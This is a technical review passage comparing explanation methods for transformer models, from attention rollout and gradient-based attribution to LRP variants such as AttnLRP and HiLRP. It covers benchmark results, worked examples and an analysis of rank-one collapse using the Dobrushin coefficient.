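| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 | 50.49 | 19.64 |
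| Transformer attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 | 54.16 | 17.03 |

Transformer attribution did best on every measure, though it led rollout by only about one point when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. The removal results in the table are for explanations of the predicted class. For explanations of the true class, Transformer attribution improved to 55.04 and 16.04, while the scores of both LRP variants hardly changed. This supports the claim that the gradient makes the explanation class-specific.

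The segmentation scores deserve less weight than the removal scores, because Chefer and colleagues did not check how well a map that ignores the image would score. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) included this control on another set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, which are usually large and centred. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame had the highest average precision and overlap of anything tested.

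The low Grad-CAM scores in the table may reflect one adaptation of the method rather than Grad-CAM in general. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method was designed for convolutional networks and that adapting it to transformers requires several choices, which papers often leave unstated. When Nishankar and colleagues ran the pointing game on ViT-Base, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 93%, compared with 64% for rollout.

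Chefer and colleagues also removed parts of their own method:

| Version | Overlap | Lowest-scored removed first | Highest-scored removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 61.95 | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 52.88 | 18.23 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 59.93 | 52.43 | 18.01 |
| Only a block near the input | 39.06 | 37.42 | 27.33 |

Using only the last block gave better overlap than rollout over all blocks, so most of the improvement comes from better layer maps. Multiplying the maps across depth adds only about two points of overlap.

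### Film reviews with marked passages

For text, they fine-tuned BERT on 1,600 film reviews and tested it on 200 others, in which people had marked the passages that justified a positive or negative verdict. For each method, they took the 10 to 80 highest-scored tokens and computed the F1 score, which combines the proportion of selected tokens that were marked with the proportion of marked tokens that were selected. Transformer attribution scored highest throughout. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list their values.

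A method that selects far fewer tokens than people marked can't get a high F1 score. If people marked 100 tokens and a method selected 10, all correctly, it would score only 0.18. The benchmark may also favour methods that ignore the class. Chefer and colleagues note that people marked whole sentences, which often contain both positive and negative words, and that partial LRP scores better because it highlights both. Rollout mostly highlighted the separator token, which is expected because it ignores the length of value vectors.

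### Dropping relevance

The relevance step is the hardest part to implement. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weights themselves:

Ā = the mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.

Later papers call this version GenAtt. It starts with the identity matrix as its relevance map and updates the map at each layer by

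R ← R + Ā × R.

The update R + Ā × R equals (I + Ā) × R, so the result is again a product of layer maps, with each new layer's map on the left. For a model with only self-attention, GenAtt therefore differs from the older Transformer attribution method only in using attention weights instead of their relevance.

The change made little difference on ViT-Base. GenAtt scored 54.61 when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first and 17.32 when the highest-scored were removed first, compared with 54.16 and 17.03 for Transformer attribution. Relevance seems to contribute very little when the gradient is already used.

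### Models with two kinds of input

GenAtt also covers models with cross-attention, where text tokens attend to image regions or the reverse. It keeps four maps: text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The first two start as identity matrices and the others start at zero, because neither input contains information from the other yet.

Suppose text attends to the image. Two maps change:

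- R(text, text) gains Ā × R(image, text), because the image states may already contain information from the text.
- R(text, image) gains R̄(text, text)ᵀ × Ā × R̄(image, image).

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the bar means that the method subtracts the identity matrix, scales each row to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. The scaling is necessary because multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries small compared with the identity.

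The first update follows the sum over paths, but the second does not. In a network with frozen attention, the text would gain only Ā × R(image, image), because information that text tokens exchanged earlier does not change how much of the image they now receive. Chefer and colleagues justify the second update's extra factor by saying that the tokens already contain context, but this is a heuristic that does not follow from how the layers combine.

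GenAtt was tested on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, by removing either image regions or words in 10,000 examples. It was also tested on DETR, an object detector, by comparing the heatmap for each detected object with the object's outline. The "low" columns give the area under the accuracy curve when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, where higher is better. The "high" columns give the same area when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, where lower is better.

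| Method | Image, low | Image, high | Text, low | Text, high | DETR average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 | 0.1 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 | 2.3 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 | 4.7 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 | 7.2 |
| GenAtt | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 | 13.1 |

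GenAtt's advantage is clearest on DETR, but the other methods had no rules for cross-attention. Transformer attribution, for instance, used only the last cross-attention map. The researchers also counted a match at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and left out small objects. They report that with a stricter threshold, GenAtt was only two to three times better than chance.

Their ablations show that the method depends heavily on accounting for the residual connection. When they kept only Ā × R at each update instead of adding it to R, average precision on DETR fell from 13.1 to 0.1. With the same change, removing the highest-scored words first from LXMERT's text gave exactly the same result as removing the lowest-scored first, so the scores no longer ranked the words usefully.

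### What the product still assumes

The two-token example shows what goes wrong when a method keeps only positive entries. (The calculation holds layer 2's attention fixed when differentiating with respect to layer 1's, because the example does not specify queries and keys.) The gradients of the output with respect to token 1's attention weights in layer 2 are −3.5 and −2.2. Multiplying by the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives −2.10 and −0.88, and GenAtt sets both to zero, so the map for layer 2 is just the identity matrix. In layer 1, gradient times attention gives

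[[0.40, 0.20], [−0.16, −0.32]].

Setting the second row to zero and adding the identity gives scores of 1.40 for input 1 and 0.20 for input 2. These scores are closer to the true contributions than rollout's, but input 2 still gets a positive score although its contribution is −0.52. Transformer attribution would also discard layer 2's attention, because the normalized relevances there are positive and the gradients are negative.

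The columns of signed entries in layer 1 sum to 0.24 and −0.12, which are the inputs' contributions through that layer's attention. Adding the contributions that bypass the attention, 0.80 and −0.40, gives exactly the correct totals, 1.04 and −0.52. The gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of layer 2, so multiplying by layer 2's map applies layer 2 a second time.

Adding the identity matrix also means that the residual connection counts as positive evidence for every class. Suppose a second class has the opposite score, −0.52. The inputs' contributions to it are −1.04 and 0.52, so only input 2 supports it. GenAtt assigns 3.24 to input 1 and 1.16 to input 2. Its map depends on the class, since input 2's share rises from 12.5% to 26%, but it still wrongly ranks input 1 above input 2.

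The balance between the identity and the attention terms also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the original output by 10 would change GenAtt's scores from 1.40 and 0.20 to 5 and 2, although every input's share of the output stays the same. In a large model, the scale affects how much weight paths through intermediate tokens receive. If typical entries of Ā are 0.01, a path with two attention steps has a weight of 0.0001, and the product is little more than a sum of the separate layer maps.

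### Later comparisons

Despite these objections, GenAtt has done well as a baseline. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) compared methods on ViT-Base by removing the highest-scored patches first, using 1,000 images from each of four datasets. GenAtt was the best existing method tested, with an average score of 53.4 (higher is better), against 43.1 for raw attention, 40.6 for AttnLRP, 35.1 for rollout and 26.9 for random scores.

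LibraGrad computes gradients with attention weights and normalization factors frozen. This raised GenAtt only to 55.2, but it raised FullGrad+, a general gradient method that does not multiply attention maps, from 48.1 to 62.8. Mehri and colleagues conclude that special combinations of attention and gradients are unnecessary once the gradients are corrected. They were promoting their own correction, but the result is consistent with the ablation in which multiplying maps across blocks added little.

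*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, used Chefer and colleagues' Transformer attribution as a baseline and extended their code for segmentation and removal tests.

Rollout continues to trail methods that use more of the network. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time, from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, an LRP baseline 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On photographs containing two classes of object, the scores were 0.15, 0.40 and 0.46. A larger gap would be expected on these images because rollout cannot distinguish between classes.

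All these methods are of limited use on newer architectures. Many vision transformers now compute attention only within small windows, merge patches between stages, or have no CLS token. Nishankar and colleagues treat rollout and attention-gradient methods as undefined on such models, because the models no longer have a single sequence of tokens through which to multiply the maps.

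## Relevance rules for attention layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is hard to apply to attention because the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply both depend on the input. The softmax denominator and the standard deviation that normalization divides by also depend on the input.

A single product shows the difficulty. If an attention weight a = 0.5 multiplies a value v = 4, the output y = a × v is 2.

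| Rule | Relevance of a | Relevance of v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Freezing a | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient times input counts the output twice, the same problem that Chefer and colleagues corrected by normalizing. The other two rules both conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer either one. Freezing the attention weights assigns relevance only to the values. An equal split also assigns it to the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token receives.

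### Freezing attention and normalization

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where gradient times input loses conservation in a transformer. The worst case is normalization. If ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, the relevance below the layer is

ε / (variance + ε) × the relevance above it.

The sum of gradient times input over a vector measures the response to rescaling that vector. Normalization cancels almost all rescaling, so with a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance remains.

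In attention, gradient times input adds an extra term to the total. The term depends on the covariance between the tokens' states and their match scores, which softmax turns into attention weights. In layer 2 of the two-token example, the match scores for output token 1 must differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the queries and keys have no bias, the extra term is −0.25, and gradient times input would assign a total of 0.27 to an output of 0.52.

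Ali and colleagues fix both problems by freezing the attention weights and the standard deviation while computing the explanation. The basic LRP rule then applies. For one entry of the value vectors, it is

R(vj) = the sum over i of A(i, j) × vj / yi × R(yi).

In practice, a programmer marks the frozen quantities as constants and computes ordinary gradient times input. The two-token example again gives 1.04 and −0.52. Only biases can absorb relevance, and queries and keys receive none.

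They tested the method on nine datasets of text, digits and molecules. They started from a fully blanked-out input, restored the highest-scored parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hateful tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.653 |
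| GenAtt | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalization frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from freezing normalization. Freezing attention as well adds at most 0.015 on any of the nine datasets. A second test removed the lowest-scored parts first and measured the error in the model's output. In this test, freezing attention reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56, but the changes elsewhere were again small. These experiments are strong evidence for the normalization rule but much weaker evidence for freezing attention.

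### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that freezing the attention weights leaves part of the model unexplained. If no relevance reaches the queries and keys, the explanation cannot show why a token received attention. AttnLRP therefore sends relevance through both the attention weights and the values, and then from the weights through softmax to the queries and keys.

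For products, AttnLRP uses the equal split. The rule agrees with the Shapley value if missing factors count as zero. A product is zero until every factor is present, so the factor that joins last adds the entire value, and each factor is last equally often. For an attention weight, the rule becomes

R(A(i, j)) = the sum over p of A(i, j) × V(j, p) / (2 × y(i, p)) × R(y(i, p)),

where p runs over the entries of the value vector. Values have the same formula, summed over i instead of p.

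For softmax, let zj be the match score that produces the weight Aj. A Taylor expansion at the actual input gives

R(zj) = zj × (R(Aj) − Aj × the sum over k of R(Ak)).

The expansion also has a constant term, which absorbs the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every match score is zero. They count the absorbed relevance as conserved, just as one can count the relevance assigned to a bias.

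Forcing all the relevance through softmax can produce enormous values. Some earlier methods passed the relevance on unchanged or divided the constant equally among the match scores. Either way, a match score of zero may receive relevance, and the next rule then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues found that both approaches produced relevances as large as 10^15 in Llama 2 for a passage about Mount Everest. With AttnLRP or frozen attention, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

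AttnLRP treats normalization the way Ali and colleagues do. It also uses the equal split in newer language models' feed-forward blocks, which multiply two signals computed from the same state.

The absorbed relevance can change an explanation considerably. In layer 2 of the two-token example, the output's relevance of 0.52 splits into 3.50 for the residual connection and −2.98 for attention. AttnLRP gives −1.49 each to the values and the attention weights. Softmax passes on only −0.06 of the weights' share, and the constant absorbs the other −1.43. The layer below therefore receives a total of 1.95 instead of 0.52.

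Following the residual and value routes down to the inputs gives 1.71 for input 1 and −0.11 for input 2. (The queries and keys would add further amounts, but the example does not specify them.) The frozen network's contributions are 1.04 and −0.52, so AttnLRP makes the negative effect of input 2 look much smaller. Each attention step halves the relevance that passes through the values, so a path through the values of ten attention steps carries about a thousandth of what it would carry under freezing. A path that uses only residual connections loses no relevance.

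### AttnLRP's test results

Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input in two separate runs, one starting with the lowest-scored parts and the other with the highest-scored, and measured the area between the two output curves. They used 3,200 ImageNet photographs with ViT-B-16 and 4,000 texts each from IMDB and Wikipedia with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also explained correct answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset. The last two columns give the proportion of cases in which the highest-scored token belonged to the answer.

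| Method | ImageNet | IMDB | Wikipedia | SQuAD, Mixtral 8x7b | SQuAD, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GenAtt | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Frozen attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Frozen attention, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

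AttnLRP scores highest in every column, though it ties with GenAtt on Flan-T5-XL. The question-answering results measure agreement with the marked answer, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

Much of the advantage over freezing comes from the rules for layers other than attention. Achtibat and colleagues began with every input-dependent factor frozen and replaced the rules for one type of layer at a time. On Wikipedia, changing the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and changing the feed-forward rules raised it to 10.93. On Mixtral, the attention rules raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, the feed-forward rules raised it to 0.78, and the rules for the routing layers, which decide which of several feed-forward blocks process each token, raised it to 0.96. Ali and colleagues had not proposed rules for gated feed-forward blocks or routing layers, so Achtibat and colleagues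 had to extend the freezing method to make this comparison.

In the vision transformer, the choice of attention rule has little effect on the score. The gamma rule, which favours positive contributions in linear layers, raised the frozen method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.13. Two larger vision transformers showed the same pattern. Achtibat and colleagues therefore recommend skipping softmax in these models when speed is important. They chose γ by searching for the best result on the same kind of removal test, so the high image scores partly reflect that search. AttnLRP also scored well below GenAtt on ViT-Base in a later comparison by Mehri and colleagues, which suggests that these rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

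### Does the product rule depend on how a network is written?

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates this axiom. Its example is the function x1 × x2 × x3, which outputs 24 for inputs 2, 3 and 4.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Relevance of x3 |
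|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 × x2) × x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1 × (x2 × x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor outside the brackets gets half the relevance, and the other two share the remainder. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, whichever order the network uses.

The proof is correct, but it applies only when the rule is used on products of two factors. AttnLRP's general rule gives each of N factors a share of 1/N, so a program that treated the triple product as one operation would assign 8 to each input. This repair would not help with standard attention, because softmax separates the two multiplications. They also cannot be reordered for the same reason, so the proof does not directly show that AttnLRP gives two explanations for the same standard transformer.

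The problem does occur in linear attention, which omits softmax. Without softmax, a network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same result. You et al. trained such a network on small images of handwritten digits and computed explanations for both orders. The two explanations from AttnLRP had a correlation of 0.79, while those from integrated gradients were identical, as the axiom requires.

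They also compared the explanations with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one pixel is set to zero. The correlations were 0.07 and −0.07 for the two AttnLRP explanations and −0.37 for integrated gradients. An explanation can therefore satisfy the axiom without being faithful.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with frozen attention on BERT-base models fine-tuned on SST and IMDB film reviews. They hid one token at a time with the attention mask, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran a ranked-removal test like the one Achtibat and colleagues used.

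| Method | SST, leave-one-out correlation | SST, ranked removal | IMDB, leave-one-out correlation | IMDB, ranked removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. This is surprising because hiding a token shifts its attention weight to other tokens, and freezing leaves out this shift. In the two-token example, the shift reversed the sign of input 2's effect. In BERT, such shifts may matter less on average than the errors AttnLRP introduces in accounting for them.

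You et al. suggest two such errors. The first occurs when all the match scores are large and similar. Changing one score slightly then has little effect, but removing it entirely can have a large one, which a Taylor expansion at the current scores will miss. Second, they argue that uniform attention leads LRP to spread relevance evenly even when the inputs contain no evidence. This argument is less convincing for the softmax rule, which gives no relevance to a match score of zero. Any relevance spread in that case would have to pass through the values.

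The advantage nearly disappears on IMDB, where the correlations are 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. suspect that longer reviews contain more words that depend on one another. The table also casts doubt on leave-one-out as a standard, because when used as an explanation it scored 3.14 on IMDB's ranked-removal test, less than half the score of either LRP method. Words that provide redundant evidence would explain this.

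The method of comparison may also have affected the correlations. You et al. rescaled each explanation so that its scores summed to 1. If the original scores had a negative sum, this would reverse the sign of every score and of the correlation. AttnLRP would be more exposed to this problem than freezing, since softmax can absorb much of its relevance and leave a total far from the class score.

To find out which layers were responsible, You and colleagues froze attention in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the rest. The correlations with leave-one-out were:

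| Layers with frozen attention | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that freezing helps most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules can be better in early ones. The SST results fit this conclusion. Freezing only layers 7 to 12 gives 0.55, slightly more than freezing every layer, and using AttnLRP's rules in layer 1 alone raises the ranked-removal score from 0.79 to 0.98. On IMDB, however, freezing the last three layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, and the highest values come from freezing the early and middle layers. The evidence for using different rules at different depths is weak, since the paper gives no error estimates and tests only one architecture.

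The two groups also reach different results on film reviews. In the ranked-removal test on IMDB, AttnLRP scored higher than freezing with Llama 2 (2.50 to 1.72) but lower with BERT (6.36 to 6.75). Llama 2's gated feed-forward blocks explain part of the difference, but AttnLRP's attention rules alone also raised the Llama 2 score from 1.72 to 2.09. The better rule may therefore depend on the model.

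### HiLRP

Neither method covers every layer of the newer vision transformers that compute attention within windows, merge patches between stages or replace softmax. In HiLRP (September 2026), Nishankar and colleagues reduce these designs to four operations:

- **Linear maps**, such as the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, use the gamma rule.
- **Products of two input-dependent quantities** send all their relevance through one factor and freeze the other. In attention, the frozen factor is the attention weight.
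- **Normalizations and gates**, including softmax, have their denominator or gate frozen.
- **Reindexing**, such as splitting heads or shifting windows, only moves numbers, so their relevance moves with them.

If every operation conserves relevance, any sequence of them does too. Supporting a new model then only requires identifying the operations it is made of. For example, patch merging joins four neighbouring patches into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix, so it is a reindexing followed by a linear map.

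HiLRP can also use AttnLRP's softmax rule, which Nishankar and colleagues compared with freezing. Freezing retained 82% of the relevance, while the softmax rule retained 29%. On ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice that of freezing. They chose freezing as the default because they wanted scores that add up to the output.

They then compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on five models, without adding rules to AttnLRP for the unfamiliar layers. Hits are from the pointing game. The total is the sum of the input scores divided by the class score, so a total of 1 means exact conservation.

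| Model | AttnLRP hits | AttnLRP total | HiLRP hits | HiLRP total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

The pointing game cannot detect the zero totals, since even a map that sums to zero has a highest-scored pixel. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the zeros to normalization layers that had no rule, the same loss of relevance that Ali and colleagues described. The comparison therefore shows the danger of leaving layers without rules and is not evidence against AttnLRP's published rules.

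HiLRP's relevance totals are also well below 1. In a reference implementation, it conserves relevance between tokens to machine precision, apart from the effects of biases and small stabilizing constants. The convolutional layers and the layer that turns pixels into patches lose more relevance.

For a test that does not depend on marked objects, they estimated Shapley values for image segments on 50 images and computed each method's rank correlation with those values. HiLRP scored 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. With a margin of error of about 0.06, only the EfficientViT difference is clear. The comparison omits AttnLRP, so it cannot show whether freezing makes HiLRP more faithful.

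Nishankar and colleagues also argue that a common test, faithfulness correlation, is useless on these models. It measures how closely the scores of masked pixels track the change in output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, while the correlation typically varied by 0.23 from one image to the next. The averages are very weak, but the variation between single images overstates their noise, which would be about 0.02 when averaging over 100 images, the sample size of their main benchmark.

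The four operations do not cover every architecture. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole image, so each location depends on all the others. HiLRP's pointing-game hit rate on this model was 86%, lower than for all but one of the other methods tested. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence through a recurrence, would need a fifth rule.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

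Attention alone has no information about word order, so transformers add it through positional encodings. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings.

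When positional encodings are added at the input, the basic rule splits relevance between each token and its position. If a token contributes 2 to one entry of a state and its position contributes 1, the position receives a third of that entry's relevance. An explanation that reports only the token's share omits that third, so its scores no longer add up to the output. Bakish and colleagues therefore treat each input as a token-position pair and score both parts.

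This correction matters only for separating the relevance of words from that of their positions. Both shares belong to the same place in the text, so their sum is the relevance of the combined vector. Ali and colleagues trace relevance back only as far as that vector, so they don't need the correction.

Rotary encodings are harder to handle because they act inside attention at every layer. Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP to compute the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, then assign half of that relevance to the rotation. They sum this positional relevance over all layers and combine it with the token's own relevance. The method would not work with frozen attention, where queries and keys receive no relevance. If position determined which word a model attended to, freezing attention would assign relevance only to the word.

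Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on removal tests with language models, including Llama 3, and on image segmentation with the vision transformer DeiT. Positional relevance alone sometimes did better than standard methods. The underlying rules conserve relevance, but the final scores include only positive relevance, so they do not add up to the output.

### Relevance of internal components

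LRP also assigns relevance to every unit between the output and the input, so it can help find the parts of a model responsible for a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues examined the language model Phi-1.5 as it completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a feed-forward neuron in layer 17 that is most active in sentences about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that the neurons influence the output, but a single example is little evidence that AttnLRP reliably finds the most important ones.

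Activation patching reruns the model for every internal value it replaces. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the old and new values by the gradient. Relevance patching uses this approximation but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, which is the unit's relevance divided by its activation.

Gradients and relevance patching can give different estimates at a normalization step. Suppose a component outputs x = 2 and the next step divides x by its absolute value, giving 1. The gradient is zero, while the LRP coefficient with the divisor frozen is 0.5. If the contrasting prompt changes x to −2, the output falls by 2. Relevance patching correctly predicts this change (−4 × 0.5 = −2), while the gradient predicts no change. If the contrasting prompt instead changes x to 4, the output stays at 1. The gradient correctly predicts no change, while relevance patching wrongly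 predicts an increase of 1.

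## What happens when many layer maps are multiplied

If every layer map has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, the rows of the product tend to grow more alike with each layer. In a deep model, such as one with 24 layers, every output unit can end up with almost the same explanation. This problem, which is easy to miss in a two-layer example, is called rank-one collapse because a matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. It affects attention rollout and the relevance rules that ignore negative contributions.

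### The Dobrushin coefficient

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the rows of a row-stochastic matrix are. To compute it, take the two rows that differ most, add up the absolute differences between their entries, and halve the total:

κ(M) = ½ × the largest value, over all pairs of rows i and k, of the sum over j of |M(i, j) − M(k, j)|.

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows do not overlap. In the two-token example, rollout's map for layer 1 has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9), so its coefficient is 0.65. The coefficient for layer 2 is 0.55.

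Multiplying by another row-stochastic matrix cannot increase the coefficient. Each row of M2M1 is a weighted average of the rows of M1, and two such averages can be no further apart than the two most distant rows of M1. They are usually closer, because the two sets of weights overlap. Any two rows of M2 share at least 1 − κ(M2) of their weight, and the shared part adds the same amount to both averages. Only the remainder can differ, so

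κ(M2M1) ≤ κ(M2) × κ(M1).

With two tokens, the two sides are equal. The rows of the rollout product are (0.62, 0.38) and (0.26, 0.74), and their coefficient is 0.36, which is 0.55 × 0.65. If the network repeated these two layers five times, the coefficient would fall to 0.006. Rollout would then give both output tokens scores of about 0.41 for input 1 and 0.59 for input 2.

Biccari and colleagues use the coefficient to bound the distance between a rollout matrix and a matrix with identical rows. Let R be the rollout matrix for d tokens and let v be the average of its rows. Their theorem states that

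κ(R) ≤ the largest value, over all rows i, of the sum over j of |R(i, j) − v(j)| ≤ 2 × (d − 1)/d × κ(R).

A small coefficient therefore means that every row is close to v. This estimate follows from classical results on Markov chains and is not claimed as new. The theorem does not determine what v looks like. The coefficient is 0 both when every token draws equally on all inputs and when every token draws only on the first input.

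### Attention as a random walk

Rollout describes a Markov chain, a random walk in which the probabilities for each step depend only on the current state. The walk starts at an output token and moves down through the layers. At each layer, it stays at its position with probability ½ and otherwise picks a position according to the attention weights. An input's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that input.

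Suppose two walks start at different tokens and use the same random choices as far as possible. Once they meet, they can stay together. The Dobrushin coefficient is the lowest achievable probability that the walks end at different inputs, for the worst pair of starting tokens.

In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, Zhang and von Delft (2025) designed a transformer to suit this kind of interpretation. It classifies simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8 × 8 lattice by temperature and by how many electrons are missing. It has two attention layers with no normalization between them, followed by a single feed-forward block. If the attention weights are held fixed, everything before that block is linear. The model classified 83% of test snapshots correctly into nine categories, about as well as a more standard design.

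Even in this model, the walk describes only where information can move, because the value matrices still change what arrives.

### Age prediction with 3 to 20 layers

Biccari and colleagues trained models to predict age from 72 variables, with 12,744 people in the training set and 1,594 in the test set. They varied the number of layers from 3 to 20 and trained each version from three random starting points. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The last column below gives R², the proportion of the variation in age that the model explains.

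| Layers | Measured coefficient | 2 to the power −L | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The third column gives the calculated value the coefficient would have if every attention matrix had identical rows, so that all tokens attended to the same variables in the same proportions. Two walks could then meet the first time they both followed the attention weights, and would remain apart only if both stayed where they were at every layer. The probability of staying is ½ per layer, so the coefficient for L layers is exactly 2^(−L).

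The measured coefficients are only 1.4 to 1.8 times this value at every depth tested. Between 3 and 20 layers, each additional layer multiplies the coefficient by 0.504 on average. This suggests that attention patterns in these models differ little between receiving tokens, and that the speed of the collapse comes mainly from rollout's fixed residual weight. With a residual weight of 0.9, the same calculation would give 0.12 at 20 layers. The apparent collapse of the rollout matrix therefore depends heavily on a residual weight chosen before the model was examined.

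Averaging rollout matrices over people can lower the coefficient but never raise it, so the matrices for individual people may have collapsed less than the averaged matrix. Biccari and colleagues also did not report the coefficient for untrained models, so their experiment cannot show how much training contributes to the collapse.

The fixed weight can even destroy differences that attention preserves. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* gives the example of two tokens that attend only to each other. Their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are as different as possible. After averaging with the identity matrix, both rows are (0.5, 0.5) and the coefficient is 0. With a residual weight of 0.6, the rows would be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so some of the difference would remain.

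R² stays near 0.69 at every depth, but this is weak evidence that the tokens' states remain distinct. The models average the final states of all 72 tokens before making a prediction, so the predictions may not depend on the states being different. The averaging also means that collapse does little harm to rollout as an explanation of these predictions. Rollout's explanation for an average of all tokens is the average row v, which is the same whether or not the rows are alike. Collapse matters more when the output comes from one token, such as the CLS token, because that token's row becomes almost the same as every other row.

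Training affects v. The total absolute difference between v and a uniform profile was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and 0.018 in untrained ones. Even the trained profiles are fairly flat, since making one uniform would require moving only 7% to 8% of the total score. The difference shows that rollout depends on training, but not that the variables with higher scores matter for the prediction.

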